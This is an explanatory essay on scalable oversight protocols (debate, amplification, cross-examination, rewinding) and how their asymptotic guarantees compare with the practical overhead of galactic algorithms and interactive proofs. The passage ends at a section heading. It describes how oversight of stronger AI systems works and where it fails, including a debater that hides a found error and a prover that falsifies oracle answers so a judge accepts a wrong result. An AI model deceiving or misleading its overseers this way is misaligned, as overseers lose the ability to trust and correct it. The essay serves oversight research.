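# Asymptotic guarantees in scalable oversight: do they survive realistic overhead?

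## Scalable oversight and what an asymptotic guarantee promises

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback on AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train AI systems by having a person score their outputs, then using an optimisation procedure to adjust the system towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the person can tell good output from bad. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body), traces the difficulty of giving accurate feedback to judges' limited skill and time. A judge who lacks either may reward wrong work, which trains the system to produce more of it.

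Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use contract drafting as their example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Whether a clause is right depends on human judgement, and a single character can matter. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The obvious way to score a draft is to have an expert read all of it, though the expert may still miss a misplaced comma. If each reading takes eight hours, scoring ten thousand drafts would take 80,000 expert hours, or about forty working years.

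Most scalable oversight proposals replace the full reading with a procedure in which AI systems do the bulk of the checking and a person settles a small part of it. Several come with mathematical proofs, which tend to have the form "given enough of some resource, the procedure works". The proofs often don't specify how much is enough.

### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who has fewer resources than either. Both systems state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win.

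Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a person who asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer and would win if the exchange stopped there. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument, so nobody lists the beaches or the weather in February, and a debater who drops the line loses, as Alice would if she switched to Hawaii. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

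Amplification dates from the same year. In Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to AI helpers and combining their answers. For example, the same traveller might now have a list of 1,024 destinations. The person asks one helper for the best place in the first half of the list and another for the best place in the second half, then compares the two. Each helper could split its 512 places into two lists of 256 in the same way, and so on down to single places. The result is a decomposition tree, in which a question is split into *q* sub-questions, each of which is split again, for *d* levels. Here the width *q* is 2, the depth *d* is 10, and the tree contains 1,023 comparisons.

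Training covers only one level of the tree at a time. The person splits a question once, the current model answers the sub-questions directly, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to predict the combined answer without help, which makes it slightly better at answering sub-questions in the next pass. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate the splitting and combining. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the person.

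Irving and colleagues point out that the two schemes are structured differently on the holiday question. If the person can rank any pair of destinations, a debate finds the best one with two statements and one comparison, since Bob can beat any inferior opening by naming a better place. Amplification needs a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length. But to open with the best destination, Alice must already have done the other 1,022 comparisons or something equivalent. Debate moves this work from the person to the debater, so any count of the work it requires has to include both.

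Theorists replace the person with a mathematical object so that they can prove theorems about such schemes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings can't be inspected. Each question put to the human judge is called a human query. The debaters can also draw on what they have learned about how people judge things, but only queries made by the verifier, the judging side of the protocol, go to a real rater. The number of verifier queries is therefore the number of human judgments a debate requires.

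A successful protocol has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that when the claim is true, the honest defender convinces the verifier with probability at least *c*, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that when the claim is false, the honest attacker keeps the probability of acceptance to at most *s*, again against any opponent. The definition requires only that *c* be above one half and *s* below it, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them. With *c* at two thirds and *s* at one third, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, shows that 83 repetitions are enough to push the chance of a wrong majority below 1%. An asymptotic guarantee leaves out this factor of 83 because it is a constant, but whoever pays the raters could be paying for 83 debates instead of one.

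### What big-O notation leaves out

That omission is conventional in big-O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how the resources a computation needs grow with the size *n* of a problem. A function $f(n)$ is $O(g(n))$, read "big O of g", if there are fixed numbers $M$ and $n_0$ such that $f(n) \le M \cdot g(n)$ for every $n$ above $n_0$. The two numbers only have to exist, so nobody has to state them, and $M$ may be a thousand or a trillion.

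Suppose one method takes $n^2$ steps and a second takes $1{,}000n + 200{,}000$. The second has the better growth rate, $O(n)$, but this notation omits both the multiplier of 1,000 and the lower-order term of 200,000. At $n = 100$, the second method takes 300,000 steps and the first takes 10,000. The second takes fewer steps only above $n \approx 1{,}171$, and this crossover point can't be calculated from the growth rates alone.

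A constant factor can also be large because it depends on quantities that a theorem treats as fixed. Suppose a method breaks each of *n* questions into a tree with *q* sub-questions per question and *d* levels, then visits every leaf. It makes $q^d \cdot n$ visits. If *q* and *d* are fixed, this is $O(n)$, the same class as reading the questions once. With five sub-questions per question and six levels, the multiplier is 15,625. In the theory of oversight, such quantities often contribute more to the constant factor than ordinary multipliers do.

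An extreme case dates from 26 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Complexity theorists had long used this name for the assumption that every algorithm for the satisfiability problem needs exponential time. The problem asks whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true, and exhaustive search may have to try all $2^n$ settings. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which appeared the next day, gives a separate refutation that an internal Claude model found and the company formalised in the proof language Lean. Both algorithms run in subexponential time. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out where its improvement begins. Even the better of the paper's two versions is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$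 variables and clauses. That threshold has more than 39,000 digits, so no input that fits in any computer's memory comes near it. The refutation removes the assumption behind many lower bounds, but OpenAI's algorithm will not help anyone solve an existing formula faster.

### The 2018 theorem

Debate's first guarantee is asymptotic in this sense. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, $H$ can solve the problems in the class called P. If an AI system proposes a solution and $H$ only checks it, the pair can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Letting an opponent reply extends this by one level, and each further round adds another. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length,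 debate can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in turn-limited Go and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided that a description of the process's state stays small.

The theorem reads, in words: for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook result does the work. Every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of the form

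$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

that is, "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move such that…", with $H$ checking the finished sequence. A debate is a playing-out of the formula. Alice chooses $x_0$, Bob chooses $x_1$, and so on. If the formula is true, Alice has at every turn a choice that keeps it true whatever Bob does, and $H$ accepts at the end. If it is false, Bob has the corresponding choices. The judge sees one path through an exponentially large tree of possible debates, and under optimal play one path is enough.

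Counting the primes below $2^{100}$ illustrates the mechanism. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false too, so Bob points to that half and Alice must split it again. After a hundred halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has then done a hundred additions and one primality test for a question about roughly $10^{30}$ numbers.

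In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate. PSPACE is also the class of problems solvable by recursion of polynomial depth, so Irving and colleagues expected the two schemes to have similar powers.

The theorem assumes optimal play. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system can achieve this, and they describe their hope that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest as "far from a solid argument". In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add that the existence of a winning strategy for the truthful debater does not imply that a learning system will find it. Most of the theory has analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides.

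The debaters also have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the honest side in the 2018 framework may have to simulate exponentially many steps to know what to say. Seven years after the theorem, Buhl and colleagues still considered it unclear whether debate would work with computationally bounded debaters. Lechner and colleagues doubt that this is the right setting. They argue that a real AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems this hard, and that its advantage over people probably lies more in what it has learned about the world than in raw computation. If they are right, a theorem about PSPACE concerns an ability that the systems under supervision will not have.

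The theorem also models the judge as an algorithm that never makes a mistake. If the judge were instead a person who gets each addition in the prime-counting debate right 99% of the time, an honest Alice would pass all hundred checks with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes such slips in its model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, and each application has to supply both rates. Lechner and colleagues found that slips can do more harm in learning from debate than in ordinary learning. In standard online learning, where a system predicts and then receives the right label, a good learner's error rate settles towards the error rate of the labels. For debate, they constructed problems for every constant *d* above 1 in which a learner with a perfect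 judge makes at most *d* mistakes, while *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they do not predict what would happen in a typical debate, but they rule out any general assurance that a slightly fallible judge causes only slightly more mistakes.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem gives no concrete figure for the work a debate requires. "Polynomially many steps" covers *n* rounds, $n^2$ rounds and $n^{10}$ rounds. If *n* is the length of the question in words, a 1,000-word question takes a thousand statements at *n* rounds and a million at $n^2$. At a minute per statement, a million statements would take one judge about eight working years. The debaters can face even more work. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for *n*-bit numbers,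 or about $10^{15}$ steps at 100 bits. Going to 200 bits doubles the judge's work and raises Alice's to about $10^{30}$ steps.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only". They concluded from them that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit how capable a well-supervised system can be. This matters because direct judging does impose such a limit. But they did not offer the theorem as an estimate of overhead, and that question stayed open for years. As late as February 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) observed that earlier work had established what debate can solve in principle without analysing how much human oversight it needs in practice. The paper then counts the bits of a debate that a judge must read.

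### Asymptotic guarantees as a research goal

In May 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI published a research agenda that made results of this type a goal and named them asymptotic guarantees. It defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a process will meet some specification if it has "enough resources", such as human data quality, training time and neural network capacity. These examples closely match the assumptions of the 2018 theorem, where an error-free judge is the limit of data quality, optimal play the limit of training time, and an unbounded debater the limit of capacity. Buhl and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the agenda, use the term more loosely, for an argument that high performance during training implies approximate alignment. They don't mention resources, though a system still needs them to reach high performance.

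The specification usually allows for some failure. According to the agenda, a guarantee based on learning theory will typically ensure success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error tolerance. This tolerance can also hide overhead. If the required resource grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, a common rate in statistics, then cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the resource requirement by a hundred, and a theorem that treats ε as fixed will not show this increase.

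UK AISI's researchers regard asymptotic guarantees as one part of a wider case for a system's safety, and they write that theoretical protocols "are not useful unless efficient implementations can be found." The institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes several about how much computation these protocols need. One is whether a factor in the computation required by a recent debate protocol can be removed or is provably necessary. The answer matters to prospective users because engineers can work on reducing this overhead only if it isn't necessary.

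Oversight's extra work is usually measured as overhead, the work a task takes under an oversight scheme divided by the work it takes without one. Work can be counted in human judgments or computation, and the choice can change whether a scheme looks efficient. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme in which the verifier can return an AI system to a saved state and question it again from there. The tests used computations that consult an oracle, in this case a small image classifier, between 256 and 67 million times. The computations were chosen so that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result. Across that range, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, whereas redoing the computation takes one query per consultation. The scheme therefore used fewer queries even on small problems, but checking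 took less running time than redoing the computation only from about seven million consultations upward, and that comparison leaves out a one-time preparation step for each computation.

Redoing the work is a convenient baseline because it always gives the right answer, but it isn't available for the tasks that matter most in real oversight. There, a scheme with a guarantee has to be compared with less demanding methods that have no proof behind them, such as a person reading one model's answer and deciding whether to believe it. The comparison should show whether the scheme does better than such a method with the same number of human judgments and the same amount of computation.

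## Why algorithms with better growth rates often lose in practice

Computer scientists often have to choose between a method with a strong guarantee and a cheaper method without one. For growth rates, the choice depends on the crossover point. Suppose an established method costs $a\,n^{\alpha}$ steps and a newer one costs $b\,n^{\beta}$, where β is smaller than α but *b* is larger than *a*. Setting the costs equal and solving for *n* gives

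$$n^* = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/(\alpha-\beta)}$$

The crossover point depends heavily on the difference between the exponents. If the newer method's multiplier is ten times larger, the crossover comes at $n = 10$ when the exponents differ by 1, and at ten billion when they differ by 0.1.

Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term "galactic algorithm" for a method that has an excellent growth rate but that nobody runs, usually because its savings begin only at input sizes that never occur. A well-known case comes from sorting networks, which are fixed patterns of comparisons that each swap two values if they are in the wrong order. Comparisons in the same layer run simultaneously, so the number of layers measures the time. Kenneth Batcher's 1968 design sorts $2^L$ values in $L(L+1)/2$ layers. In 1983 Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi found a network, now called AKS, in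 which the number of layers grows only in proportion to *L*, the best possible growth rate.

The problem with the AKS sorting network is its large constant multiplier. Michael Paterson's simplified version, from 1990, has a bound of about $6{,}100L$ layers, where *L* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values. For a million values, *L* is about 20, so Paterson's bound is 122,000 layers, while Batcher's network has 210. The two are equal at $L = 12{,}199$, or $2^{12{,}199}$ values. Donald Knuth writes in *The Art of Computer Programming* that Batcher's method is much better "unless n exceeds the total memory capacity of all computers on earth".

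### Matrix multiplication

Fast methods for matrix multiplication range from one that people use to one that nobody could run. The schoolbook way to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes $n^3$ multiplications and almost as many additions. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, this becomes eight multiplications of half-size blocks. In 1969, Volker Strassen found that seven are enough if the blocks are first added and subtracted in the right combinations. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains that a method for small matrices also works on large ones, because each entry of the small matrix can itself be a block. Applying Strassen's method repeatedly to smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to $\log_2 7$, which *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) rounds up to 2.808. For matrices with 1,024 rows,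 applying the method ten times takes $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

Strassen's original scheme has a better growth rate than the schoolbook method but uses 18 block additions at each level instead of four. *Parallelizing Complex Matrix Multiplication* (2026) gives the leading coefficient of the operation count as $1 + q/3$, where *q* is the number of block additions, so Strassen's coefficient is 7. In total, Strassen's method takes $7n^{2.807} - 6n^2$ operations and the schoolbook method takes $2n^3 - n^2$. The crossover formula, which uses only the leading terms, gives $(7/2)^{1/0.193}$, or about 667 rows. Including the lower-order terms reduces this to about 654.

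Programmers can lower that figure by stopping the recursion before it reaches single numbers. If they apply Strassen's trick once and multiply the seven pairs of blocks by the schoolbook method, the whole multiplication takes $1.75n^3 + 2.75n^2$ operations, which is fewer than the schoolbook method alone needs for any *n* above 15. This moves the crossover from 654 rows to 15, and the growth rate stays the same as long as they keep applying the trick to every block larger than that.

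Constants also don't carry over from one method to another. Multiplying two complex numbers in the obvious way takes four real multiplications, but a well-known trick does it with three. For schoolbook matrix multiplication, the trick lowers the leading coefficient by a quarter, from 8 to 6. With Strassen's method, the trick raises it by a sixth. The formulas in *Parallelizing Complex Matrix Multiplication* give 18 for using Strassen's method directly on complex numbers and 21 for using the trick, which takes three real matrix products.

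After Strassen, decades of research lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.371339 in 2025 and 2.371177 in August 2026. The two records differ by 0.000162, and nobody runs either method in practice. If the newer method's multiplier were twice the older one's, the newer method would be faster only for matrices with more than about $2^{6{,}170}$ rows.

OpenAI then lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected 2.

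OpenAI's proof of the upper bound does not give the multiplier. It is non-constructive, so it shows that fast methods exist without producing one. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". The theory discards constants early. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) re-proves the bound using asymptotic rank, which is the limit, as *N* grows, of the *N*-th root of the number of multiplications needed for *N* copies of a problem taken together. One step in the proof converts an approximate method into an exact one and can multiply the number of multiplications by $\binom{dN+2}{2}$, where *d* depends on the approximation. With $d = 1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, that is a factor of about 500,000, but its thousandth root is only 1.013,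 and the *N*-th root approaches 1 as *N* grows.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs an explicit algorithm. For any exponent above 9/4, he builds a fixed pattern for multiplying large block matrices and applies it recursively, as Strassen did with his two-by-two pattern. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" and its hidden constants "enormous". He gives no figure, but the conditions in his proof imply that even to get below Strassen's exponent, the pattern must have more than $10^{100}$ rows, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

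A much better construction could exist, but a lower exponent might not be enough to make it practical. For example, a method using $10^6 \cdot n^{2.25}$ operations would overtake Strassen's full recursion only at about 1.8 billion rows, where a single matrix has more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ entries. According to Maier, the November paper shows that multiplying two matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions at every size from two rows up. This limit is not very tight at ordinary sizes. At 1,024 rows it is about 3 million, and Strassen's method uses 282 million. Nobody has found a practical method in the gap between the two or ruled one out.

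### What operation counts leave out

All these figures are based on the assumption that every arithmetic operation takes the same time. On real hardware, moving a number often takes longer than computing with it. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor from 2017, can carry out about 70 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from its main memory. A well-arranged matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it, so it can keep the processor busy. Adding two blocks allows no such reuse. Each addition reads two numbers and writes a third, which takes about as long as 210 operations inside the multiplication.

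Strassen's method saves multiplications by doing more additions, so slow additions hurt it badly. The operation count predicts that one level of the method beats standard multiplication above 15 rows. If its 18 block additions take 210 times as long as that count assumes, the crossover rises to roughly 3,800 rows. Jianyu Huang, Chenhan Yu and Robert van de Geijn measured the crossover on a V100 in 2018, after merging the additions into the multiplication to reduce memory traffic. This recovered part of the difference, and one level of Strassen beat Nvidia's own library from 1,536 rows upward, by at most 11%. Two levels beat it only from 7,680 rows, by at most 19%.

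A second disadvantage of Strassen's method is rounding error. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits, about seven in the format these V100 tests used. Strassen's method computes some entries of the answer by adding and subtracting large intermediate products. If those products are around a million and the true entry is 0.001, rounding can wipe out every correct digit. The schoolbook method computes each entry only from its own row and column, so large numbers elsewhere in the matrix don't affect it.

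Splitting work across many processors can change the ranking again. Processors have to exchange data, and some layouts keep several copies of each matrix to reduce the traffic. *Parallelizing Complex Matrix Multiplication* finds that, with even modest copying, splitting the work stops helping far sooner for Strassen's method than for the schoolbook method. In one case, a calculation based on bandwidth alone gives a crossover point, but the fuller analysis finds none. The same may well apply to oversight schemes, where counting only human judgments or only rounds of debate could produce a crossover that disappears once we include the other overhead.

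### Impractical methods that became practical

Some methods that were impractical at first are now routine. Robert Gallager developed low-density parity-check codes in his doctoral work at MIT in 1960. These codes add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct transmission errors. They outperformed the other codes of the time, but decoding required repeated passes over the message, which the hardware of the day couldn't do at a reasonable cost. Engineers largely ignored the codes for three decades. Turbo codes, which appeared in 1993 and also need repeated passes, revived interest in the approach, and researchers rediscovered Gallager's codes in 1996. Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use them.

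Gallager's codes needed little more than cheaper arithmetic to become practical. If the cost of computation halves every two years, it falls by a factor of about 260,000 in 36 years, so a method that is a hundred thousand times too expensive can become ordinary within one career. Offsetting an overhead of $10^{100}$ would take about 332 halvings, or more than six centuries at the same pace.

Interactive proofs, the theory that debate grew out of, needed much more than faster hardware to become practical. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover carries out a computation and convinces a verifier that the result is right, while the verifier does far less work than the computation would take. Some problems can be checked this way with no extra work for the prover. Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. To check a claimed product $C = AB$,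 the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications and as many additions, instead of $n^3$ of each. If *C* is wrong, each random vector exposes the error with probability at least one half, so 20 vectors leave less than one chance in a million of missing it.

General programs need a more complex method. The prover records every intermediate value of the program and expresses the program's rules as equations those values must satisfy. It then encodes the record with so much redundancy that a single false value spoils a large share of the encoding, and a verifier who reads a few random positions will probably notice. Researchers call the encoded record a probabilistically checkable proof, and by 1992 they knew that a constant number of positions was enough, however long the computation. In the same year Joe Kilian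 showed that the prover can send a short cryptographic fingerprint instead of the whole record, then reveal only the positions the verifier picks. Silvio Micali later removed the need for back-and-forth messages.

For the next two decades, the theory had excellent growth rates but no working software. In 2012, Srinath Setty, Richard McPherson, Andrew Blumberg and Michael Walfish built a system called Pepper and reported that it improved on the performance of earlier theory by 20 orders of magnitude, the ratio of three trillion years to one second. They still described the system as practical only in some cases.

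Several changes produced the reduction. Yuval Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky had shown in 2007 that the prover could treat the encoded record as a mathematical function and compute only the values the verifier requested, instead of writing out the whole record. Pepper combined this with a more compact way of turning programs into equations, and it spread the verifier's preparation over many runs of the same program. The prover's work still grew with the square of the program's length until a new encoding by Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry, Bryan Parno and Mariana Raykova made the growth nearly linear. Pinocchio, a 2013 system that used this encoding, produced 288-byte proofs for any computation and typically checked them in about 10 milliseconds, which for some programs was faster than running the program.

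Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced a different family of protocols in 2008. A direct implementation took the prover about $S^3$ steps for a computation of $S$ steps. In 2012, Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced this to about $S \log S$ by improving the algorithm. For a computation of a million steps, that cuts the prover's work from $10^{18}$ steps to about $2 \times 10^7$, a factor of 50 billion.

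Cryptocurrencies were the field's first large market. Zcash, launched in 2016, uses short proofs of this type to show that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom. These proofs are usually called SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes them as widely used in practice.

The verifier now does very little work, but the prover's overhead is still large. In May 2025 the company Succinct reported that its SP1 Hypercube software could prove 93% of a sample of Ethereum blocks (batches of transactions on the cryptocurrency network) in under 12 seconds each, using a cluster of more than a hundred graphics cards. One ordinary computer can re-execute a block in under a second, so a proof that occupies a hundred cards for ten seconds takes at least a thousand times as much machine time. This can be worthwhile for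 Ethereum, because thousands of computers would otherwise repeat the same work. An AI system usually has one overseer, who would have to justify that overhead for a single check.

### Why a human judge breaks these proofs

Proofs that took less computation would not solve the oversight problem, because all these systems require the verifier to know exactly what program the prover is running. In Freivalds's check, the random vector mixes the columns of a matrix, and the verifier can still compute with the mixture. The general-purpose systems do something similar when they evaluate the program's equations at random points that correspond to no real input. But a human judge who can say whether clause 12 of a contract is fair cannot answer a question that is a random mixture of clauses 12 and 40, and no equation predicts what the answer would be.

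In complexity theory, a proof technique relativizes if it still works when both sides can consult an oracle, such as the one that stands for the human judge. Ordinary interactive proofs do not relativize, which researchers at UK AISI consider a disqualifying defect for AI safety. This is the main technical reason for having two debaters. Chen and colleagues explain that a second, opposing prover restores the property.

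Even a cleverer design could not do this with one prover for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof relativizes for all computations. Suppose a computation puts many questions to an unpredictable oracle, and its output depends on every answer being right. A prover could falsify any one answer, and the verifier could find the false one only by asking the oracle every question itself.

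Chen and colleagues make two assumptions that avoid this case. The first is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover who wants to change the result must falsify more than that fraction, so spot checks will find a false answer quickly. If the prover has falsified 1% of the answers, 459 random checks find at least one false answer with probability 99%, whether the computation consulted the oracle ten thousand or ten billion times. If the prover has falsified only 0.01%, the same probability requires about 46,000 checks.

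These figures cover only the spot checks, which are not enough on their own. A prover might give true answers to questions that would never come up in the computation. One query to the judge will confirm an answer, but checking whether the question belonged there could mean repeating the computation up to that point. This gets harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. In the protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover first commits to all the questions and answers at each stage by sending checksums, short numbers calculated from the full list. The verifier then works backwards. It checks that the last stage follows from the one before, picks a few positions in that earlier stage to examine, and continues until it reaches the original input.

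For *d* stages, the verifier makes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ queries, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. A cryptographic version needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ queries and a fixed number of rounds, but it protects only against provers that cannot break the cryptography.

Chen and colleagues argue that human judgment already contains errors, so an output that depends on every answer is not very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works poorly for their example of contract drafting. Suppose a contract passes only if each of its 1,000 clauses passes, and five reviewers vote on each clause. Changing three of the 5,000 votes, all on the same clause, reverses the verdict, so the computation is robust only for ε below 0.06%. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because a bare majority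 on one clause is still about 1/2,000 of all the votes. The spot checks would need more queries than reading every clause once.

The second assumption is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which has enough algebraic structure for the old techniques to work again. The verifier then needs only one query. Human judgment has no known structure of this kind, but a database does, because a standard construction extends any table of zeros and ones to such a polynomial. However, the verifier's query will usually fall outside the original table, and computing the polynomial's value there generally requires reading the whole table, which the protocol counts as one query regardless of who does the reading.

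### Four kinds of overhead

A large overhead can have several causes, which need different remedies. Some of it may be slack in the proof. A theorem gives an upper limit on running time, and researchers often choose a loose limit to keep the proof short. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) measures the slack in one of the two October 2026 refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It compares the algorithm with the best known methods for satisfiability, which is a harder test than comparing it with exhaustive search. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original analysis put the crossover at $2^{33{,}858}$ clauses. Without changing the recursion itself, the paper reduces this to about $2^{420}$ by choosing smaller groups at each level, counting some quantities exactly and replacing a brute-force step at the bottom.

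A crossover of $2^{420}$ is still too large to reach in practice, and Majdoddin shows that most of the remaining gap comes from the structure of the algorithm. The algorithm recurses on a network of *K* nodes and beats existing methods only if its overhead per unit of data is below a fixed threshold, which is on the order of 1/10,000 for general formulas. Majdoddin proves that this overhead is at least $1/\log_2 K$ for every algorithm in a class that includes all the known constructions, so getting it below 1/6,000 requires *K* to be larger than $2^{6{,}000}$. If the overhead fell as $1/\sqrt{K}$ instead, 36 million nodes would be enough. He concludes that no algorithm in the class can beat existing methods on general formulas with fewer than about $2^{6{,}000}$ variables, however good its constants are.

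Overhead of that second type is provably unavoidable, but only for stated classes of methods. Majdoddin's limit does not cover algorithms that combine the pieces of the network in ways his class excludes. Oversight theory usually requires the protocol to treat the human judge as a black box. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of queries under this restriction. Beating that bound requires dropping the restriction and assuming something about how human judgments behave, as Chen and colleagues do with their low-degree oracle.

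Engineers can remove a third type of overhead without changing the theorem or getting around a lower bound. Merging Strassen's additions into the multiplication removed overhead of this type, as did much of the work that turned probabilistically checkable proofs into software. Nobody can predict how much overhead engineering will remove. The researchers who built Pepper reduced it by 20 orders of magnitude in a field that most people had dismissed, while 57 years of work on Strassen's method have produced gains of 10 or 20% on large matrices.

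The last type is the easiest to overlook because it depends on a parameter that the theorem treats as constant. One graph algorithm tests whether a small pattern can be obtained from a large network by deleting and merging parts of the network. For any fixed pattern, its running time grows modestly with the size of the network, but the multiplier depends on the pattern. For a pattern of four points, the multiplier exceeds a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. The running times that Chen and colleagues give in their overview also omit, for simplicity, factors that depend on the desired reliability and on the length of each question to the oracle. When the oracle is a person, that length is how much the person has to read.

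## Debate over a fully written argument: checking one disputed step

In the simplest debate protocol with a stated overhead, one debater writes out an entire argument, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Researchers call this cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced to debate in 2020. In its general form, the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it.

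In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the protocol for a computation of *T* steps, some of which are questions for a human judge. Alice carries out the computation and writes down the result of every step, predicting the judge's answer where a step calls for human judgment. Bob carries out the same computation and names a step he claims Alice got wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on. The judge reads those results and checks the disputed step, which takes at most one human query. Alice wins if the step is correct; otherwise Bob wins.

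If Alice's claim is true and she is honest, every step is correct and she wins whichever step Bob disputes. If the claim is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, because a transcript without such a step would end in the true answer. An honest Bob finds the bad step by running the computation himself. The honest side therefore wins every time if the judge always gives the same answer to the same question.

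The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the rest. If the search finds 500 studies and each needs three judgments, a person following the instructions would make 1,500 judgments. In the debate, Alice predicts all 1,500 and quotes the passages that support them, Bob disputes one, and a person answers that one question. The count is the same if the researcher also leaves the plan to Alice, who then has to justify it step by step in the transcript.

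For this idealised judge, debate saves human queries once an argument contains at least two judged steps. The judge also reads much less than in a debate that repeatedly halves the computation, like the prime-counting debate of 2018. To find one bad step among a million by halving, the judge must read about 20 snapshots of the whole computation, or 200,000 words if each snapshot is 10,000 words of working notes. In cross-examination, the judge reads only the disputed step and the results that feed into it.

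Part of the saving comes from assuming that one debater is honest. The rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues doesn't assume this, but it needs about 76 queries instead of one, and its single AI system takes about 60 times as long as the computation on the largest problems. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Truthfulness is the larger problem, because if Bob finds an error and says nothing, Alice wins and the judge never learns of it. Equal ability matters less, because an honest debater only has to be able to run the computation, and the theorem holds even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

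### Forty-three bits for a trillion gates

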